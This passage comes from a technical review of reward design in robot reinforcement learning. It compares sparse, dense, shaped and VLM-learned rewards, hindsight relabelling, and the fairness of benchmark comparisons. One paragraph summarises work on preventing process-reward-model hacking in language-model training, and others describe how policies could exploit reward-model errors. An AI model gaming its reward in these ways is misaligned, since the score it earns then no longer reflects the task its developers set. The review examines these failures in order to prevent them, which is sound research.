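| Flipping a light switch | 60.4% | interfered with learning | helped |
| Pressing a button | 59.4% | interfered with learning | helped |
| Opening a window | 54.7% | helped | helped |

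On the other two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the VLM's accuracy was 47.7% and 48.5%, no better than chance. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the sparse reward, while RL-VLM-F's returns fell below those of the sparse reward.

The direct reward was not always safer when the model's answers were more accurate. It interfered with learning on the burner task, where accuracy was 70.2%, but helped on the window task, where accuracy was only 54.7%. Where the errors occur probably matters more than how many there are. Suppose the model gives a finished task a score of 0.2 and a near miss 0.9. With the sparse reward of 1 added, finishing earns 1.2 per step and the near miss earns 0.9. Finishing now leads by 0.3 instead of 1, so a slow or risky final movement may no longer be worthwhile. Using the same scores as a potential keeps the values of all actions in the same order.

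The comparison measures returns, not success rates. In these experiments, an episode continues after success and gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, a robot that always reaches the goal after 50 steps and stays there gets a return of about 60, and one that takes 100 steps gets about 36. A lower return may therefore mean that the robot succeeds more slowly or less reliably, not that it fails at the task.

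In another experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. At each level of accuracy, they trained 20 robots to open a door. Learning was clearly faster at accuracies of 60% and above. Below 50%, the robots tended to do worse at first than with the sparse reward, because the potential led them away from the goal. They still learned the task eventually, even when every answer was wrong.

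More surprisingly, all versions of VLM-PBRS eventually outperformed the sparse reward, including the one with only wrong answers, so some of the benefit must come from something other than guidance towards the goal. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it comes from better exploration. This is possibly because adding a potential is equivalent to changing the robot's starting values. A potential that is positive everywhere makes those values optimistic, so the robot's estimates fall in places where it finds no reward, and it tries others. The small gains on the drawer and the door may have the same cause. A shaping reward that outperforms the sparse reward may therefore contain no information about the task, and a random potential would be a useful control.

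### Rewards that only resemble a potential

Some rewards use a potential without having the form that the proof requires. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compare each camera image with a written goal and with the image from the start of the episode:

Φ = 0.7 · (similarity to the goal) − 0.3 · (similarity to the start).

The paper calls Φ a potential, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to its reward. The reward adds a bonus that grows with Φ, plus an extra reward for progress with no matching penalty for setbacks. With the paper's suggested settings, the bonus is about 0.37 per step when Φ is 0.8. A robot that stays there for ten steps collects about 3.7, and none of it is subtracted when the episode ends.

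Reward-Zero's results don't show whether this causes trouble in manipulation, because the learning curves are for a four-legged robot walking to a target, and the baseline already had a hand-written dense reward. On images from successful attempts, mostly at manipulation tasks, the reward was positive for only 13 of 18 steps forward, so even with the correct form, a potential like this would often give the wrong signal.

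Other rewards can be converted to potential-based form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this for rewards that encourage exploration. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up learning.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple conversion for language models that earn a reward for a correct answer and a learned reward for each step of reasoning. Without discounting, the conversion subtracts the episode's average learned reward from each step's learned reward, so step rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 become −0.3, 0.3 and 0. The adjusted step rewards always sum to zero, so the final answer alone determines the return.

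In a dataset of about 84,000 recorded answers, the original step rewards often reversed the intended order. Of all the answers, 44.8% were correct but did not have the highest total for their question, and 3.2% were wrong but had the highest total. The conversion removed both kinds of error. The same arithmetic would work for an undiscounted robot episode, but only once the episode had ended. It would also make the reward for a good grasp depend on everything else the robot did in that attempt.

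### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a robot with a few hundred practice episodes may never get close to. Robo-Dopamine's other ablations show how much the quality of the potential can matter, even when the shaping formula stays the same. Success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0% with one of the three progress estimates instead of their average, and to 63.2% without the demonstration of the new task. Some of the drop may come from judging success less accurately, since the same model provides the potential and judges success.

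Discounting can also make an accurate potential awkward to learn from. If progress rises evenly over 200 steps, a step from 0.800 to 0.805 earns

0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800 = −0.003.

The robot gets a negative reward even though it is moving forward as it should. Moving forward is still the better choice, because standing still would earn −0.008. But a robot whose value estimates start at zero will at first rate both as worse than actions it hasn't tried. Lowering the potential by 1 in every state except the end adds 0.01 to the reward for each step before the last, which makes the reward for the forward step positive. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but early exploration may be quite different.

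The guarantee also takes the success reward as given. In VLM-PBRS, this reward comes from the simulator, so preserving its optimum preserves the real task. Robo-Dopamine instead gives the success reward when its own model estimates progress of at least 0.95, so the shaping preserves the optimum of a reward that is itself learned.

Suppose the model scores a bowl lying upside down next to the plate at 0.7, when the true progress is 0.3. This error affects only the potential, so it may slow the robot's learning but doesn't change the optimal policy. If the model instead scores the bowl at 0.96, the robot receives the full reward for success. Tipping the bowl over could then be the optimal policy, and potential-based shaping would preserve it.

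Tan and colleagues tested the model on 180 real recordings, divided equally between successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 167 (92.8%) correctly. But this test used a different rule, based on progress over the whole recording, so it doesn't measure the rate of false successes at the 0.95 threshold.

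## When does the sparse reward do as well, and how fair are the comparisons?

Simulated robots trained with Robo-Dopamine's learned reward ended up succeeding only slightly more often than those trained with the sparse reward. The sparse reward tends to catch up when the robot already succeeds fairly often and more practice is easy to get. It can also do better than the dense reward if the dense reward is misleading. Where the learned reward does better, part of its lead may come from extra data, better-suited settings or the choice of tasks.

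### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA inside a world model, here a network that generates video of what the camera would see after each action. Generated video has no exact object positions to check, so both rewards they compared came from trained models. For the sparse reward, a small image classifier gave 1 if it put the probability of success at 50% or more. For the dense reward, a two-billion-parameter VLM took four consecutive frames and chose a progress level from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by 10.

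Jiang and colleagues found that the robot learned faster at first with the dense reward, but final success was similar with both. Each practice episode also took about three times as long to generate with the dense reward, so even if it had halved the number of episodes needed, generating them would have taken about one and a half times as long as with the sparse reward. The researchers therefore used the sparse reward in all their main experiments.

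The sparse reward probably worked well here because the VLA was already partly competent. After fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 13.8% to 63.6% of attempts, depending on the suite of LIBERO tasks. The learning algorithm, GRPO, runs a group of G episodes and makes the actions in the better-than-average ones more likely. If every episode in the group gets the same reward, the algorithm learns nothing from it. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

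1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a policy succeeds 13.8% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 70% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 0.8%, and more than 99% of its practice would be wasted on groups with no successes.

Practicing in generated video also helped. WoVR used 2,500 LIBERO episodes per suite to train the world model and did the rest of its practice in generated video, which raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. When Jiang and colleagues used the same 2,500 episodes to run GRPO directly in LIBERO, success rose only to 44.6%. Faster early learning matters more on a physical arm than it did in this experiment, because each physical episode takes time and somebody has to reset the scene.

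An accurate sparse reward is also hard to beat with a learned judgement of the same episodes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained policies on three Robomimic tasks, with three runs each. They compared the true success reward with a single score that a VLM gave each episode after watching all of it. The policies did nearly as well with a VLM trained to score progress as with the true reward, but much worse with one trained only to recognise success. One possible reason is that a mistake about success changes the reward from 0 to 1, while a mistake about progress usually changes it less.

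They then trained a physical arm on two tasks and tested each policy in 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general VLM for robotics | 10% | 45% |

With both tasks combined, the person's lead over RoboReward is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. All three rewards came only at the end of an episode, so the experiment compares how accurately each source judged the outcome. It does not show how much feedback during the episode would have helped.

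### Reusing failures as successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for a robot that almost never succeeds to learn from a sparse reward, by treating its failures as successes at a different goal. If the robot tries to push a box to a marked spot and the box stops 15 cm to the left, the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the place where the box stopped as the goal. The second copy contains a success, so the robot learns how to push a box to that place. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, what it learns about one position helps with others nearby.

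"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests its method on a puzzle in which a program flips one of n switches at a time to match a target pattern. Without relabelling, the program solved the puzzle for up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved it for up to 50 switches, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

On a simulated arm, the researchers used three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and moving a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of them from the sparse reward alone, and almost perfected all three with relabelling. They then replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

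r = λ · |g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ,

where g is the goal position, and x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action. With λ = 0, the reward penalises the remaining distance. With λ = 1 and p = 1, it equals the reduction in distance. The arm didn't learn any of the tasks with any of these rewards, whether or not the algorithm relabelled its episodes. Adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

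Andrychowicz and colleagues give two possible reasons, the first being that the shaped reward differs too much from the condition for success. In the pushing task, the box had to end within 7 cm of the goal. If the reward is the negative squared distance in metres, moving the box from 8 cm to 6 cm away turns a failure into a success but raises the reward by only 0.0028. Moving it from 30 cm to 29 cm away raises the reward by 0.0059, and the attempt still fails.

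The other reason is that shaping penalises clumsy attempts. If an untrained arm's touch brings the box 5 cm closer 30% of the time and pushes it 5 cm further away 70% of the time, each touch moves the box 2 cm further away on average. The arm therefore gets more reward by leaving the box alone, and the researchers saw this behaviour in some experiments. The sparse reward doesn't penalise a bad push more than no push, so the arm can keep trying.

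These were simple hand-written formulas, and the more elaborate staged rewards of Popov and colleagues did work for stacking bricks. Relabelling also needs more than a success check. The algorithm needs a record of where the object ended up and a way to compute the reward for any other goal. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box, but it is less clear which goal a half-folded towel has achieved.

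### When the dense reward is flat or wrong

A learned reward can score every step and still give almost no guidance. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) rewarded a simulated arm using a VLM's score for how well camera images matched a written description of the finished task. The score hardly changed for most of an attempt, because images of the gripper far from the cube and slightly nearer to it look about equally unlike the finished task. A policy trained on this reward never succeeded.

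The researchers then wrote separate descriptions for approaching the cube, aligning with it and grasping it, and scored each image against the description of the current stage. The arm grasped and lifted the cube in about 98% of 1,000 test episodes when a small network chose the stage. When a fixed rule chose the stage from the distance to the cube, the paper reports a success rate of 94% in one place and 84% in another.

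The stages made the VLM's scores useful, but during the main training a fixed rule selected the stage using exact positions from the simulator. The robot also received a bonus of 1 for success and started from gradually harder positions. Ateş and colleagues did not train a policy with the bonus and the easier starts but without the VLM, so it is unclear how much the learned reward contributed beyond these aids. They also tested only one short task, with at most 40 steps per episode.

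A noisy reward can help early in training and hinder it later. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, proposed Dense2Sparse, a method that switches from a dense reward to a sparse one after a set number of episodes. A network estimated a block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm, and a formula converted this estimate into the dense reward. The error matters little while the gripper is 30 cm away, but it is large compared with the precision needed to grasp a block 5 cm wide.

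On the block-lifting task, the policy succeeded 99% of the time with Dense2Sparse, 65% with only the dense reward, and 60% with only the sparse one. A policy trained on a dense reward computed from exact positions did as well as Dense2Sparse, which suggests that estimation error was the main problem with the noisy dense reward. The results come from three training runs with each reward. The "sparse" reward for lifting wasn't sparse in the usual sense, because it gave 1 for touching the block and 1.25 for grasping it, as well as 2.25 for lifting it.

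The sparse reward did not remove every effect of the error. On the simpler task of reaching the block, the policy trained only on the sparse reward succeeded 95% of the time. Its success rate fell to 50% when Luo and colleagues rotated the camera by 5 degrees and to 33% when they rotated it by 10, while Dense2Sparse stayed at 100%. The sparse-reward policy used the same faulty position estimates to choose its actions, and the sparse reward alone gave it too little feedback to learn to compensate.

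Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, compared exact and learned rewards more directly. They trained an image classifier on ten demonstrations of each task. Its estimated probability of success, rescaled to between −1 and 1, served as the learned dense reward. For the learned sparse reward, they rounded the same estimate to success or failure. They trained policies with four algorithms and five runs for each combination. One of the algorithms, PPO, failed in nearly every case. The table gives the average success rates for the other three, DDPG, TD3 and SAC:

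| Task | Exact dense | Exact sparse | Learned dense | Learned sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pendulum | 98% | 86% | 98% | 71% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 99% | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| Pushing an object | 93% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 89% | 84% | 65% | 58% |

The learned dense reward beat the exact sparse reward only on the pendulum. On both reaching tasks, the arm sometimes hid the target from the camera, and the classifier then misjudged success. On average, dense rewards did better than sparse ones of the same quality, but an accurate sparse reward did better than an inaccurate dense one on every task with an arm.

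Even this result depends on the algorithm. On the two-joint arm, TD3 succeeded 8% of the time with the exact sparse reward and 52% with the learned dense one, while DDPG and SAC each succeeded 97% of the time with the sparse reward and 45% with the dense one.

### Extra data, settings and tasks

Most learned rewards are trained on extra data, such as the recordings Liang and colleagues used to train Robometer. To separate the benefit of the data from that of the reward, researchers would have to let the sparse-reward robot learn from the same recordings, for instance by pretraining its policy on them or adding them to its stored experience. When methods get the same data, their results can be much closer, as in the near-tie between GAIL and success visitation matching on Robomimic.

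Settings can also favour one reward over another. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 throughout, which handicaps a reward that comes late much more than one that comes at every step. Krack and colleagues used the same default settings of a standard PPO program for every reward, but those defaults may still suit one reward better than another. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method, so a sparse-reward baseline might do better than the published one if its discount factor, exploration and learning rate were chosen as carefully.

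The choice of tasks can decide the outcome before training starts. Almost any working dense reward will beat a sparse reward that never leads to a success within the training budget. When the sparse reward eventually leads to near-perfect success, as on the two tasks Liang and colleagues chose for Robometer, a learned reward can only improve on it by speeding up training. Results are easier to interpret when researchers report how often the starting policy succeeded and choose tasks that cover the whole range of starting success rates.

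A plot of success against episodes also leaves out computing time. In experiments by Mohtasib and colleagues, policies with image-based rewards took nearly twice as long to train for the same number of steps. For DDPG, the average rose from about 23 hours to 40. Given the same training time, a robot trained on the sparse reward could have practised for almost twice as many steps.

### Few runs and misleading averages

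Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. If half of all runs with the sparse reward reach the goal within the budget, three runs have a one-in-eight chance of all failing and the same chance of all succeeding. Two laboratories that each do three runs of the same experiment could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the sparse reward works.

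Detecting a difference between two rewards takes more runs than most robot papers report. If 50% of runs succeed with one reward and 80% with the other, researchers need about 39 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lee and colleagues used three runs in simulation, and Mohtasib and colleagues used five. So few runs are enough when one reward always works and the other never does, but not for the smaller gaps that are common in fine-tuning.

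Different summaries of the same runs can also lead to different conclusions. McLean and colleagues trained each method on Meta-World ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This keeps one lucky run from deciding the comparison. But if eight runs reach 90% success and two never learn, the ordinary mean is 72% and the interquartile mean is 90%. The interquartile mean leaves out the two failures, even though preventing such failures is one of the main benefits a learned reward might have.

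Krack and colleagues instead reported the fraction of runs that solved each task, which makes complete failures visible. They tested a policy every 50,000 steps and counted the task as solved if the policy succeeded ten times in a row. Having up to 20 tests in a million steps makes this standard easier to meet. A policy with a constant 80% chance of success would pass a single test 11% of the time, but at least one of 20 tests 90% of the time. Choosing the best saved copy of a policy, as Yang and colleagues did for STDR, creates a similar bias unless they test that copy again on new episodes.

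### A benchmark whose rewards changed

McLean and colleagues found that the developers of Meta-World had replaced its hand-written rewards without documenting the change. Later papers compared their results with published figures based on different rewards. On a set of ten tasks, the published success rates were 88.7% for a method called MOORE and 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. The older method's figure was close to the 71.4% that McLean and colleagues got with the original rewards, while MOORE's came from the newer ones. The change in rewards accounted for MOORE's 17-point lead, because when McLean and colleagues trained both methods on the newer rewards, MOORE succeeded 83.2% of the time and Soft Modularization 84.9%.

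*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the difference between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to the benchmark's rewritten rewards.

A claim that a learned reward beats Meta-World's dense reward is therefore incomplete unless the paper gives the version. An improvement over the older rewards may be due more to their awkward scale than to the learned reward. Comparisons with the sparse reward avoid this problem as long as the success condition has not changed, which is one reason to include a sparse baseline even where everyone expects it to fail.

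### Do scores for reward models predict training results?

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of time and compute, so researchers often test reward models on recorded attempts first. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 such recordings with human-checked labels. A model scores each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its mean absolute error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones.

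The simulated experiment measured the error of versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, then used each version to train policies on the three Robomimic tasks. Accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83. On the physical arm, which tested only two models, RoboReward had an error of 0.665 and trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, whose error was 0.906. Large differences in accuracy seem to matter. But the simulated comparison included a version with no training on robot data, so the correlation may be of little help in choosing between two good models.

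The mean absolute error also treats harmless and harmful mistakes alike. A model that scores every success 4 instead of 5, and every failure 2 instead of 1, has an error of 1 but still ranks all attempts correctly. Another model might be right about everything except one kind of failure, such as holding the bowl just above the plate, which it scores 5. If such failures make up 5% of the recordings, the model's error is 0.2, but a robot trained on its scores could learn to fail in that way.

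*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) emphasises a success detector's precision (the share of reported successes that are real) because false successes push training in the wrong direction. Precision depends on the policy as well as the detector. A detector that recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures has 95% precision on a test set with equal numbers of both. If the robot succeeds only 5% of the time, the same detector's precision is 50%, so half the rewarded episodes are failures. A balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate a detector's precision at the start of training, when the robot rarely succeeds.

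The content of the test recordings also matters. Most of the robot recordings available to Lee and colleagues were successes, so they made artificial failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these examples, their smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark, but it hardly changed on the part with real failures (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures help the model cover more robots and scenes. But most of the benchmark's test examples were made in the same way as the training examples, so the results may exaggerate the benefit for a robot whose failures differ from the artificial ones.

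A good average can also hide large differences between robots. RoboReward had the lowest overall error of the 22 models tested, but its error was 1.394 on recordings from a two-armed robot. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 114 methods, provides a more diagnostic test with 1,117 annotated videos. It checks whether a model can tell a movement from its effect, a constraint the robot broke from one it respected, and a lasting result from one the robot later undid. It also includes camera views that don't show enough to judge the task.

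The wording of the instruction can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, built ROBORMBENCH from 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. They found that paraphrasing an instruction could substantially change a VLM's progress score for the same video, sometimes from failure to success or the reverse. *D&A* (2026) includes a smaller test of the same kind, with ten wordings for each of 14 tasks.

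The instruction usually stays the same during training, so the robot doesn't receive contradictory rewards for the same movement. The wording may still decide whether a learned reward beats the sparse one, and a researcher who tries several wordings and reports the best will overstate the result. Training on varied wordings seems to help. When Krack and colleagues gave their model new paraphrases, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

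### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start every robot from the same policy, with the same learning algorithm and the same exact success check. It would need more than two kinds of training run:

| Reward and data | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse reward | Baseline |
| Sparse reward, with the learned reward's data used in another way | Measures the value of the extra data |
| Sparse reward plus shaping from a random potential | Measures the value of better exploration alone |
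| Sparse reward plus the learned reward | The method under test |
| Sparse reward plus a named version of a hand-written dense reward | Shows how much accurate guidance could help |

If a reward model was trained on a million recordings, it may be impossible to use all of that data in the sparse-reward run. The demonstrations closest to the test tasks would be a reasonable substitute. Where tasks allow relabelling, the sparse reward should also be tested with hindsight experience replay.

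Researchers should choose the tasks before seeing any results, and include some where the starting policy never succeeds, some where it succeeds about 5% of the time, and some where it succeeds about 30%. They should tune the settings, including the discount factor, on tasks outside the final test, with the same number of trials for each kind of run. If a reward depends on a written instruction, they should fix several wordings in advance and report results for all of them.

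The main result should be the final policy's true success rate on new episodes, rather than that of the best saved copy. Plotting every run separately would show which ones never reached the goal. Plotting success against both practice episodes and computing time would show whether a reward that needs less practice also needs less computing time. If success with the sparse reward is still rising when training ends, the test supports a claim about learning speed but not about the best success rate each reward can reach.

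With six tasks, five kinds of run and 39 repetitions, the test would take 1,170 runs. At ten minutes each, roughly what Tao and colleagues needed to learn PickCube from images, that is about 200 hours on one graphics processor, though a large VLM or a harder task would take much longer. On a physical arm, at 45 minutes per run, the test would take more than five weeks of continuous practice, not counting the time to reset the scene. A full comparison is therefore realistic only in simulation, with fewer runs on a real robot to check whether the largest differences carry over.
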